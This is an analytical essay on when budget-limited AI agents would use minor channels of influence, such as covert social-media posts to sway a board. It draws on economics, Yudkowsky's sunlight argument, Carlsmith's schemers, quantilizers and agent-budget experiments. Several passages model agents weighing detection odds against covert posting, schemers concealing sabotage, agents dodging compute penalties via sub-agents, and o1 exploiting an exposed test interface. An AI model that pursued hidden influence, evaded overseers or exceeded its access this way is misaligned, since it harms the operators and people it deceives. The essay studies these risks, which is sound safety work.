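| 1% | 2 | never |

An agent with little compute stays off the network mainly because its compute is more valuable elsewhere. As compute becomes plentiful, the expected loss from exposure becomes the main deterrent, and near the top of the compute range, a tiny change in the odds of detection matters more than a fivefold change in budget.

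The loss may also grow with the budget. If discovery means shutdown, the agent loses everything its main channel would have brought, which is more for an agent with a larger budget. If each unit of posting carries a 0.4% chance of that loss, the agent starts posting at a budget of about 79, when spare units are of little enough use elsewhere to justify the risk. It stops at about 1,200, because by then it has too much to lose. So if an agent with a modest budget posts, it could be wrong to assume that one with a larger budget would post more.

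By contrast, an agent that has already failed has more reason to try minor channels. If the directors have rejected its report, it has little left to lose from exposure, and it may have unspent compute that is now less useful elsewhere. Simon expected a setback to make an agent consider more options, and here the setback also makes those options more attractive.

### Which small options get a look

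An agent can apply the shadow-price rule only if it knows each channel's return, and it rarely does. Three models from computer science and economics cover agents that have to learn these returns, and each has different implications for small options.

Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out when a program should stop thinking and act. They defined the value of a computation as how much it improves the expected outcome of the action the agent chooses, minus what the agent loses by taking the time to compute.

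Suppose 500 tokens of work on the report add 0.3 percentage points to the chance of adoption. The agent believes that a 500-token post has a 10% chance of adding 0.8 points and otherwise adds 0.05. The post's expected gain is 0.125 points, so the agent works on the report if it doesn't check further. Learning the post's actual effect would change the agent's choice one time in ten, and would then gain 0.5 points. The average gain from checking is 0.05 points, as much as about 83 tokens of work on the report would add, so checking is worthwhile if it takes 50 tokens but not if it takes 200. If the post could add at most 0.25 points, the agent shouldn't spend any tokens checking, because no finding could make the post the better choice.

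As under rational inattention, whether the agent examines a channel depends more on the channel's best case than on its average. But here the agent's effort is measured in tokens instead of information, so a long thread takes more effort than a short profile page with the same answer. In the simplest version of Russell and Wefald's method, the agent also judges each computation as if it would act immediately afterwards. It can then miss a channel that takes two steps to assess, because neither step alone would change its decision, so it neglects more than it should.

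The economist Martin Weitzman, in 1979, solved the problem of choosing which options to investigate, and in what order, when the agent can finally take only one. Imagine an agent that may approach the board by a single route. Investigating an option costs *c* and reveals its payoff *v*. Weitzman gave each option a reservation value *z*, which solves

*c* = E[max(*v* − *z*, 0)]

In words, an agent already holding a sure payoff of *z* would expect to gain just enough from investigating the option to cover the cost. The best policy is to investigate options in descending order of *z* and stop once the best payoff found so far exceeds every remaining *z*.

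| Option | Payoff if it works | Chance | Cost to investigate | Average payoff | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post that may reach an undecided director | 20 | 5% | 0.1 | 1 | 18 |
| Email to a director | 10 | 50% | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Comment under someone else's post | 1 | 50% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The agent looks into the post first, although its average payoff is a fifth of the email's, because checking it takes little effort and might reveal a large payoff. Usually it doesn't, and the agent moves on to the email. It gets to the comment only if the email fails too, which happens a little under half the time. If the agent has to open an account before it can learn anything about the post, and this raises the effort of investigating from 0.1 to 1, the post's reservation value falls from 18 to 0 and it drops from first to last on the list.

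Weitzman's agent makes one choice, but an agent that acts hundreds of times and learns what works faces something closer to bandits with knapsacks, a model that Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins introduced in 2013. A bandit problem is a choice among slot machines with unknown odds, and a knapsack problem is about filling a bag of limited size. In the combined model, each choice brings an uncertain reward and uses up uncertain amounts of one or more resources, and play stops when any resource runs out. One of their algorithms keeps updating a weight for each resource and picks the option with the best ratio of reward to weighted resource use, with optimistic estimates for options it has rarely tried. Every option therefore gets a few trials early on, including the bad ones.

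An agent with limited compute can still use minor channels if a second limit restricts its use of the major ones. Suppose an email to a director takes 500 tokens and has a payoff of 10, while a post takes 500 tokens and has a payoff of 0.1. An agent with 10,000 tokens sends 20 emails and never posts. If the mail system allows only five emails, it sends five and spends the remaining tokens on 15 posts. It posts because those tokens have no better use, and an extra token is now worth a hundredth of what it was. Someone counting actions would conclude that the agent mainly posts on social media, although the emails bring 97% of the payoff.

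Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* that an agent can lose nearly all of its attainable gain if it ignores how much of its budget each option uses. In their worst case, the agent can develop any of *K* lines of search, and a step along any of them brings the same gain, but a step uses κ times as much of the budget on every line except one. On a large budget, an agent that looks only at gains can expect no more than about 1/*K* + 1/κ of what was attainable. With 20 lines and a 20-fold difference in budget use, that is 10%. An agent that tries each line once and then chooses by gain per unit of budget gets almost all of it. Zhang and colleagues study the search for better computer programs, but nothing in the proof is specific to programs. An agent that ranked channels of influence by payoff alone could pass over a minor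 channel that needed few tokens and was the best use of them.

Engineers have started to build agents that pursue weaker options less often as their budget runs down. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for question-answering agents that scores each line of inquiry and raises the score to the power 1/*r*, where *r* is the fraction of the budget left. The agent then picks lines with probability in proportion to the result. If two lines score 0.8 and 0.4, the agent picks the weaker one a third of the time with its whole budget left, 6% of the time with a quarter left, and 0.1% of the time with a tenth left. An agent that treated channels of influence this way would try minor ones at the start of a task and then drop them. Seeing it look at a social network early on would therefore be weak evidence that it meant to use the network.

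### Copies, sub-agents and shared risk

An operator can run many copies of one agent, and whether this makes minor channels more attractive depends on what the copies share.

In the example where the threshold is 40, ten copies with a budget of 30 each neglect the minor channel if each has its own report to write, just as a single copy would. If all ten pool their budgets on the same report, they have 300 units but still only one main channel to spend them on, so they spend about 2.6 units on the minor channel.

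Pooling takes coordination, since each copy has to read what the others have done. This general overhead hardly affects the result, because it would have to use up 260 of the 300 units to bring the pool back to the threshold. Overhead specific to the minor channel matters more, because the whole net gain from using that channel is worth 3 units of budget with a pool of 300 and 0.26 with a pool of 100. If agreeing on who posts what takes more than that, the agents should not use the channel.

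Compute spent on set-up works the same way. Suppose that before its first post the agent must spend 1 unit on opening an account and writing a tool to run it. The threshold rises from 40 to about 171. Just beyond it, the agent goes straight to about 1.3 units of posting, whereas without the set-up it would start with a trial post. Once the tool exists, the threshold for the next task is back at 40. Between 40 and 171, an agent therefore posts only if somebody has already done the set-up, as a marketing department does when it gives its agent a working account for whatever reason.

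Sub-agents, helper agents that a lead agent starts and directs, lower the cost of looking for minor channels of influence. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its strongest generally available model, reports that in the company's own testing the model could coordinate hundreds of sub-agents, or even more than a thousand. The sub-agents needn't be as capable as the lead agent, so they can run on cheaper models. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (the text it reads) and $40 per million output tokens (the text it writes). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. At the bottom of the range, Yotta Labs (2026), a vendor, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50.

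Suppose that judging one channel means reading a 20,000-token thread and writing a 500-token verdict:

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost to screen 1,000 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $180 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $180 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $45 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $2.25 |

At $2.25 per thousand channels, a lead agent could have its helpers screen ones it would never examine itself, but their mistakes would cost more than the screening. If Luna wrongly recommends 5% of 1,000 useless channels and Fable 5.2 rereads those 50 threads, the rereading costs $9, four times as much as the screening.

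Reusing stored text makes an extra look even cheaper. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens when Fable 5.2 reuses text it has already processed. An agent that has loaded 100,000 tokens of background for its report can use all of it to consider a question about posting for 2 cents, compared with 80 cents to read it afresh. The agent may therefore do much of the work of understanding a minor channel while working on the main one.

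But copies also share the risk of exposure, which can deter them from posting. Suppose a copy working alone has a 1% chance per unit of being caught posting, and would lose 20 if caught. Its expected loss is 0.2 per unit, and it has good reason to post once its budget passes about 46. If the operator would shut down all ten copies after catching one, the loss is 200 and the expected loss is 2 per unit, which rules out posting. Having more copies also raises the chance that at least one is caught. If 100 copies each run an independent 1% risk, that chance is 63%.

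The shared risk of exposure restrains a copy only if it counts the other copies' losses as its own. Copies that share a goal should do this, but copies that each care about their own task would ignore the nine tenths of the damage that falls on the others, and would post more than is good for the group. A single careless copy can also expose the rest even if they are cautious, so an agent that expects some of its copies to post anyway gains less by holding back.

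### Cheaper tokens, and what absorbs them

Li's November 2026 paper for the research group Epoch AI, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The estimate may not apply directly to the worked example, but if the budget there grew 4.6-fold, it would rise from 30 to 138, well past the threshold of 40, and the minor channel would get about 1 unit.

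But this holds the agent's other opportunities fixed. Suppose the number of main channels grows from one to four in the same year, because the agent can now draft a budget, build a prototype and run a pilot as well as write the report, each with the same returns. Each main channel then gets 34.5 of the 138 units and still returns more than 2 on its last unit, so the minor channel gets nothing, as before. More compute lowers the threshold only if better uses don't take up all of it.

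For now, better uses seem to be absorbing the extra compute. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed, both at Google and across all providers, was growing about tenfold. Epoch AI stresses that this comparison is rough, because the token counts mix large and small models. Use is growing even faster inside OpenAI. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* tracks researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices. At that pace, use rises 4.6-fold in a little over two months. None of these figures measures the shadow price of compute inside a particular agent, whose allowance depends on its operator and may not follow world supply, but they do suggest that an operator with spare capacity has plenty of other uses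 for it.

But some kinds of work are quickly getting cheaper, which may make an agent more likely to bother with minor channels. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for 0.04 cents. The price of the newest models falls much more slowly. Fable 5.2, for example, costs only 20% less per token than Fable 5.1 did. Judging whether a director reads a social network probably takes a fixed amount of skill, so its price should fall at something like the faster rate, while the agent can keep using the best model available for its main task. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks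 are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice, and answering science questions is very different from judging what would sway a director.

Demand for agents might also fail to keep up with supply. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the hardware produced over two years could run enough top-tier agents, working day and night, to match the weekly hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States, by comparison, has about 100 million knowledge workers. They leave open whether demand will grow to match or there will be a glut of agents. In a glut, the shadow price would fall towards zero, and only the exposure cost and the set-up cost would discourage an agent from using minor channels.

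Some agents might still use minor channels of influence during a compute shortage. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models' tokens and push everyday use towards smaller models. Small models would then have the cheapest tokens and the least valuable alternative uses for them, so they might take up minor channels before the most capable agents do. But the chips they run on could serve a large model, so their tokens are cheap only while nobody has a better use for the hardware.

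## The argument that a capable AI leaves no gain unused

Under the budget rule, an agent leaves a channel alone whenever it can gain more by using its tokens elsewhere. Some arguments about advanced AI seem to imply the opposite, that an agent could be so capable and persistent that it passes up nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, made one such argument about sunlight in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024).

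### The sunlight argument

Yudkowsky was answering people who expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He pictures the AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, a structure called a Dyson sphere. About one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light reaches Earth, so leaving a gap for it would cost the AI that share of its energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. The argument has four premises:

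1. A small cost is still a cost. An AI that leaves a gap has slightly less energy for everything else it wants.
2. An AI that is indifferent to life on Earth has no reason to bear that cost.
3. Training AIs on harder and harder problems selects for persistence, so developers will end up with AIs that don't stop after collecting a few gigawatts.
4. An AI that would settle for a few gigawatts may build, or turn itself into, one that wants as much as it can get.

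If all four are true, Earth loses its sunlight. Yudkowsky adds that people couldn't count on buying it back, because the AI could probably use the light to produce more of what it values than they could offer in exchange.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the argument in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. You could keep forty-one stones in your house with almost no effort, they write, but you almost certainly don't. Eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts to stay alive. The AI would supply that power, they argue, only if it cared about keeping people alive more than about anything else it could do with the power.

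### Keeping a gain and looking for one

The claim that an agent won't give up a small gain already within its reach is easily confused with the claim that it will spend effort to find and take every small gain. Exhaustive optimization requires the second claim, but Yudkowsky argues mainly for the first. At the end of the essay, he restates his point narrowly, saying that a powerful mind won't give up even a small fraction of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in.

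In the sunlight case, sparing Earth takes effort. The book's website points out that collectors closer to the Sun than Earth would naturally orbit faster, so a gap that followed Earth would be hard to maintain, and that heat from the collectors would cook the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. An AI that makes no effort without a reason would therefore take Earth's light. But it also wouldn't post on a social network, because there the effort lies in posting.

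Yudkowsky and Soares test the 800 gigawatts by the budget rule, with energy in place of tokens. Most posts will fail that test while the report still needs work.

One of Yudkowsky's own remarks supports the view that an agent would neglect minor channels. He observes that if Arnault spent $77 on one random thing after another until his money ran out, he would still be very unlikely to buy any particular thing, because he would be broke before he reached three billion purchases and there are far more possible purchases than that. Likewise, an agent with 10 million tokens can make at most 20,000 small moves of 500 tokens each. It has far more than 20,000 to choose from, counting every person it could write to, every place it could post and every way of phrasing the point, so it could use all its tokens and still leave nearly all of these openings untouched.

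One passage in the essay comes closer to the claim about searching. If training gives an AI a jumble of a hundred goals, Yudkowsky expects at least one to be so broad that the AI can always do slightly better by spending a little more energy. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page on the book's website, makes the same argument about an AI whose only goal is to paint a car red. The AI could keep increasing its certainty that the car was red, and then build defences to stop anyone ever painting it blue.

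This is a good reason to expect a capable agent with such a goal to use its spare tokens, but a weaker reason to expect it to use any given minor channel. The red-car AI would presumably check the paint before it wrote to newspapers about car colours. An agent that is never satisfied starts with the most useful option and works down the list until its budget runs out.

An AI may pass up even an easy gain if something weighs against it. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares under the post *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing humanity would probably gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He thinks an AI might care about people slightly, which could be enough to spare them when the gain is so small. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%, partly because rapid development could wreck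 the human habitat. Similarly, a weak trained tendency to stick to the assigned task could be enough to keep an agent from making a post that would raise the chance of adoption by 0.1 percentage points.

### The chess engine that fights for every pawn

Yudkowsky uses Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, to show that persistence needs no emotion. Stockfish defends its pawns tenaciously when an opponent attacks them. The same search finds both winning moves and moves that save pawns. A programmer could write a version that lets a pawn be captured once its win is secure, but Yudkowsky argues that this version would be more complicated.

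However, Stockfish can't examine every possible game of chess, since there are around 10¹²⁰ by a famous estimate. *Modern Chess AI Whitepaper* (2026) attributes the strength of modern engines to how they allocate limited computation, since they must decide which lines to search, in what order and how deeply. Russell and Subramanian write that a program that always worked out the right move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. So Stockfish defends a pawn when its search finds a threat, but it leaves almost all possible lines of play unexamined. The comparison suggests that a strong agent keeps the small gains it knows about but doesn't look for all of them.

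Stockfish also defends its pawns because losing one usually makes it less likely to win. In the board game Go, the player with more points wins, and the size of the margin doesn't matter. DeepMind trained its program AlphaGo to win by any margin, and late in games it often gave away points for nothing. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, explain why with a formula for the chance of winning:

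P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β*m*))

Here *m* is the program's predicted winning margin in points, and β measures how reliable that prediction is. Take β = 5, a plausible value near the end of a game. Going from half a point behind to half a point ahead raises the chance of winning from 8% to 92%. Going from 1.5 points ahead to 2.5 raises it from 99.94% to 99.9996%. A slight error in the program's estimates hides a difference that small, so the estimates don't reliably distinguish a good move from a wasteful one.

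The Go programs that do play for every point needed an addition to their design. Morandin and colleagues changed what their program maximizes, so that at the most extreme setting it plays as if every game were even. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, which gets a separate reward for its score, unlike most other Go programs that learn by playing themselves. AlphaGo, a simpler program in this respect, gave away points, but only ones it didn't need in order to win.

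An agent that cares only about whether the directors adopt its proposal is in AlphaGo's position once adoption is nearly certain. A post might still help, but by less than the agent can measure. In a close vote, the same post could be worth writing.

### What training selects for

Yudkowsky's evidence for persistence is a security test of o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model had to break into a program on another computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program hadn't started because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network and found that someone had left open the interface controlling the test machines. It used the interface to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the hidden text. OpenAI had trained o1 by rewarding reasoning that led to correct answers, and Yudkowsky argues that this also taught it to notice errors, back up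 and try another route.

o1 was persistent, but the whole task was at stake and its usual route had failed. Simon's theory also predicts a wider search after a setback. The test doesn't show whether o1 would have pursued many small improvements if the main route had worked.

Training rewards persistence when it changes the result, and a post that adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of adoption changes the result in about one run in a thousand. In Yudkowsky's example, not everyone picks up a $20 note in the street, but somebody will try to pick up a billion dollars if a market anomaly makes it free. That prize is large, and many people who notice different things are in a position to spot it. Copies of one model have the same training and probably overlook many of the same openings.

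Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, in *Can we just make it lazy?*, that companies won't sell a lazy AI, because users want the AI to do what they ask. This commercial pressure is a reason to expect thorough work on the assigned task, but a customer who orders a report and pays by the token has no reason to want a hundred posts as well. Someone ordering a publicity campaign would want the posts, but in that case influence is part of the assigned task.

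Training might even select against looking for extra channels. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "schemers" for models that behave well during training in order to gain power later. Unlike other models, a schemer has to work out that behaving well serves its long-term goal, and keep checking whether the time has come to escape or take over. If it also undermines its developers in the meantime, it has to plan each act of sabotage and avoid getting caught.

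Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation a schemer's extra reasoning would use. If a model performs up to 10,000 steps of computation in sequence for each input, and needs at least ten of them to conclude that it should behave well, it has about 0.1% less computation for the task that training rewards. A schemer might also have a simpler goal, which he estimates would save at most 0.0001% of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On balance he thinks the extra reasoning matters more, but he calls the calculation hazy and notes that it might not apply to a model that can store the conclusion and reuse it. Both effects could also be too small to matter if training has a lot of slack, meaning that such small differences don't affect which model it produces.

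A secret campaign of small posts would take a scheming agent a lot of effort, because it would have to choose, write and conceal each one. It could instead decide once to behave well, then store and reuse that decision. Carlsmith compares a spy in the Manhattan Project who merely pretends to be loyal with one who sabotages the work. Only the first can act exactly like a loyal employee. A schemer could likewise act as a well-behaved model would until a large opportunity arose, so minor channels should be among the first things a careful schemer gives up. Carlsmith also describes the opposing view that a model far more sophisticated than its overseers would find all this easy. That would reduce the effort of hiding a post without making the post more useful.

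These arguments assume that the amount of compute an action uses affects whether the agent takes it. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill, whom Willison (2026) quotes, complains that "work costs nothing to an LLM", so language models keep adding to a program when they should be simplifying it. If an operator pays for the tokens and sets no limit, and training never penalized waste, the agent has no reason to use fewer. It might then post a great deal, but it would do so whether or not the posts achieved anything, so this wouldn't be exhaustive optimization.

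### Whether an agent that settles for enough stays that way

A satisficer with a good report would leave minor channels alone even if it had tokens to spare. Yudkowsky's fourth premise is that we can't rely on it to remain a satisficer. Stuart Armstrong argued this in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). For any goal, an agent that maximizes expected utility does at least as well on average as one that settles for less. If the satisficer can reach its target, it can also do so by turning itself into a maximizer, and that may be easier than working out a complicated plan.

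A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer has to change itself to meet its target. A game-show contestant wants an expected prize of at least nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, but she gets ten if she turns those down. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will hold out for ten, which raises her expected prize to nine and meets the target.

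The result depends on what satisfies the contestant. Suppose instead that she values each paperclip up to the ninth but not the tenth. Her expected utility is then 8.5 whether she changes or not. Another reader recommended this definition because an agent that looks only at the expected number would be content with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. Armstrong replied that an agent that fits this definition is already a maximizer whose goal has an upper limit. Either way, it has no reason to build a successor that aims for more, though it might still have reason to raise its chance of getting nine, as with the red car.

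A satisficer that has already reached its target has no need to change, though its goal doesn't forbid it. The danger that it will change is greatest when its own methods fall short of the target and it could easily build a successor that pursues the goal harder.

But a successor also has limited compute. In the earlier example with a threshold of 40 units, a satisficer with 30 units that turns itself into a maximizer still has 30, and it will put all of them into the report. It is no longer willing to stop early, but it will post only if it acquires more compute or runs out of better uses for what it has.

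### Proposals for milder agents

Some researchers want to build agents that pursue their goals less hard because they worry about Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once people or machines aim at it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version for AI agents that maximize a proxy, a stand-in for what people want. If such an agent is capable enough, the result is catastrophic unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about those wants. An agent with suitably limited capabilities can use a much cruder proxy and still improve on the present. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can find in advance the point at which optimization becomes dangerous, so developers need to limit it on principle.

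One design is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions, such as what people usually do in the same situation. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the best tenth or hundredth. Picking from the best tenth makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as great.

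Suppose one employee in a thousand would promote a report through fake accounts. A quantilizer that picks at random from the best tenth of employees' actions would do this at most 1% of the time. Employees also seldom build maximizers, so the quantilizer would rarely do that either. But if 5% of employees post openly about their work and it helps, the quantilizer might do it half the time. It would therefore avoid strange actions but could still use many minor channels of influence, because they are ordinary.

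Rare actions can also add up. If an agent has a 1% chance of using fake accounts in each decision, it has an 87% chance of using them at least once in 200 independent decisions. Taylor found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and a commenter on the forum post *Laziness in AI* makes a related point about harmful plans that consist of many small steps.

A penalty on computation would discourage minor channels more directly. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* points out that an agent can escape such a penalty by getting something else to do the thinking, such as sub-agents whose tokens don't count. If the agent has the same small chance of finding this escape at every step, it will almost certainly find it eventually, and the penalty will no longer restrain it. The author hopes that a penalized agent would take the first acceptable action it found and therefore often miss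 the escape, but doesn't expect a simple version to work.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects uniformly weaker optimization because it would reduce performance too much. It is more favourable to training that gives no reward for outcomes beyond a short horizon. An agent trained this way to write reports would get no reward for a post that influenced a vote the following week, so training would do little to teach it to post.

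Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any such training would last. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they predict that penalizing an AI for working too hard would produce only "a surface patch", which would fail as the AI became capable enough to cure cancer or redesign itself. They think that pushing towards a goal is a simpler and more stable structure for a mind than pushing a little and then stopping. These are predictions about systems that nobody has built. The Go programs are a small counterexample to the claim about simplicity, but they could not redesign themselves, so they are not evidence about stability.

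### Ignoring openings without being mild

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* also gives an example of a maximizer that stops early. A machine sells tickets for *c* each, and each ticket has a random number between 0 and 1 printed on it. The player may buy as many as they like but can cash in only the best. If the best so far is *b*, another ticket improves on it by (1 − *b*)²/2 on average. Another ticket is worth buying only if this exceeds *c*, so the player should stop at the first ticket above 1 − √(2*c*).

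Compare this player with a satisficer who stops at 0.8 whatever tickets cost:

| Price of a ticket | Maximizer stops at | Tickets the maximizer buys on average | Tickets the satisficer buys on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.000002 | 0.998 | 500 | 5 |

At a price of 0.02 per ticket, the two players behave identically. The maximizer is right to stop buying when it does, because it aims for the highest payoff after subtracting what it spends on the search. The statistician I. J. Good called pursuing this aim type II rationality. When tickets become 100 times cheaper, the maximizer buys ten times as many, while the satisficer buys the same number as before.

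An agent that ignores a thousand minor channels may therefore be as single-minded as Stockfish. It ignores them because looking for openings takes compute, and it passes up only those that aren't worth the compute. Suppose the agent that never posts comes across the password to the system that records the directors' votes. It can now secure adoption using a few hundred tokens. A satisficer whose report had already met its target would not need the password, but the maximizer would use it unless the expected loss from exposure was too high.

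## Experiments on how AI agents spend a limited budget

If an agent stays off a social network because it is short of compute, it should eventually join as compute gets cheaper. This assumes that the agent adjusts its spending to prices and its budget. Researchers have tested that assumption on language models by giving them more tasks than they had the compute to finish, or by charging them for each action.

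Rational inattention predicts that an agent will neglect minor channels, and exhaustive optimization predicts that it will exploit them. Both assume that the agent puts its effort where the return is highest, but they differ on how many lower-return channels it will also use. In these experiments, models often put their effort in the wrong place. Such an agent could use some worthless channels and miss some good ones, whatever its budget.

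None of the experiments offered the models a channel of influence. The researchers assigned the tasks and usually stated what success was worth, whereas an agent deciding whether to post has to think of posting and guess what it would achieve. The results therefore apply only to an agent that has already noticed an option. The experimental choices were also easier than deciding whether to post, so an agent that misspends its budget on them will probably do no better with channels whose effects it can barely measure.

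### Six problems under one budget

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models contests of six problems, with a single budget for each contest. Three of the problems needed little computation, two needed more and one needed a lot. They came in random order and were worth one point each. There were 50 contests each in olympiad mathematics, competitive programming and abstract puzzles. The budget was a number of tokens when the models could only write, and a number of computing actions when they could run code. Each model was allowed 20% or 80% of what it had used without a limit.

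To find out how well a model could have done, they ran each problem on its own at five budget levels, five times per level, and recorded how often the model solved it. A program then went through all 46,656 ways of giving the six problems one of these levels or nothing, and kept the one with the most expected correct answers that the contest budget could cover. With six models, two settings, two budgets and three subjects, there were 72 comparisons. The best allocation beat the model's own score in 71 of them and tied in the other. These are the average numbers of correct answers out of six in programming, when models could run code:

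| Model | Own score, 20% budget | Best allocation, 20% budget | Own score, 80% budget | Best allocation, 80% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.60 | 4.90 | 4.10 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.78 | 2.96 | 4.72 | 5.46 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.02 | 3.90 | 4.06 | 5.06 |
| Hy-3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 4.80 | 5.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.56 | 4.52 | 5.08 |

The best allocation has an unfair advantage because it relies on results the model couldn't have known during the contest. It also uses the highest of several success rates, each based on five runs, which favours lucky results. Some gap would appear even if the models allocated their budgets well, so the count of 71 out of 72 is weaker evidence than it seems. The size of the gaps is better evidence. On the 20% budget, DeepSeek-V4-Pro could have solved nearly twice as many programming problems as it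 did.

Wang and colleagues also compared the models' choices with an equal split of the budget. They counted a problem as solved under the equal split if any of the model's single runs had succeeded on a sixth of the contest budget or less. When the models had no tools and the 80% budget, the equal split beat their own choices for three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, or four according to its results section. This test is also generous to the equal split, since one lucky run is enough, but it suggests that some models would have done better by dividing the budget equally.

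The models made different mistakes under the two budgets. In the setting where models could run code, the researchers looked at the problems that the best allocation included but the model missed. With the 20% budget, the most common cause for four models was having used the budget on other problems. This accounted for 42% of GLM-5.2's misses, 59% of Claude Opus 4.8's, 66% of GPT-5.5's and 95% of Hy-3's. Qwen3.7-Max most often started too late, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro most often failed to submit a finished answer or misread its tools' output.

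With the 80% budget, four models missed problems most often because they started one they could solve in isolation, then gave up before submitting an answer. This accounted for 67% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's misses, 55% of GPT-5.5's, and 38% each for GLM-5.2 and Hy-3. Qwen3.7-Max still tended to start too late, while Claude Opus 4.8's misses were split evenly among four causes.

A tight budget made models neglect some options, often ones that would have earned more than those they pursued. They still weren't thorough with a looser budget. An agent like this might not write a useful post because an earlier task used up its tokens, and with more tokens it might start the post but not finish it.

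The order of the problems also mattered. Without tools, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first, with either budget, even though the order was random. With the 20% budget, models spent between 20.5% and 52.9% of their output on the first problem, depending on the model, compared with about 17% for an equal share. Which minor channels an agent uses could therefore depend partly on which ones happen to come up early.

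General capability didn't clearly explain the gaps. Wang and colleagues expressed each gap as a percentage of the best allocation's score and compared these percentages with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than fifty benchmarks into one scale. The gaps differed by 9.6 to 21.0 percentage points on average between models within 3 points of each other on the index, and by 12.0 to 19.2 between models more than 4 points apart. In mathematics without tools and with the 20% budget, GPT-5.5, the highest-ranked model, had the largest gap (44%), and Qwen3.7-Max, from the middle of the ranking, had the smallest (4%).

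One reason is that the researchers compared each model with what it could solve by itself. A stronger model can solve more problems, so it also loses more by choosing badly among them. But the comparison covers only a handful of models of similar strength, so a link could still appear across a wider range of strengths. Longer prompts also explain little of the gap. When two of the models saw all six problems but had to solve only one, their success rate fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

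Wang and colleagues then tested three models on the 20% budget with a rule that made the agent take one step that used budget on every problem before taking a second on any. The rule helped all three in programming, raising DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 2.60 to 4.10, but in abstract puzzles it cut Hy-3's score from 1.22 to 0.48. The researchers' explanation is that a first attempt at a program reveals more than a first attempt at a puzzle, because the program either compiles and passes some tests or doesn't. A brief look at a social network reveals very little about what a post would achieve, so an agent that quickly tried every channel would probably waste much of its budget.

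### Effort that goes into lost causes

An agent whose main channel is failing has more reason to try minor ones, but only if it notices the failure while it still has tokens. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict failure. It ran GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four environments: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that take several searches to answer, real software bugs, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space. The researchers recorded each run, replayed it to the same model, and asked at each step how much more budget the task would take. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible.

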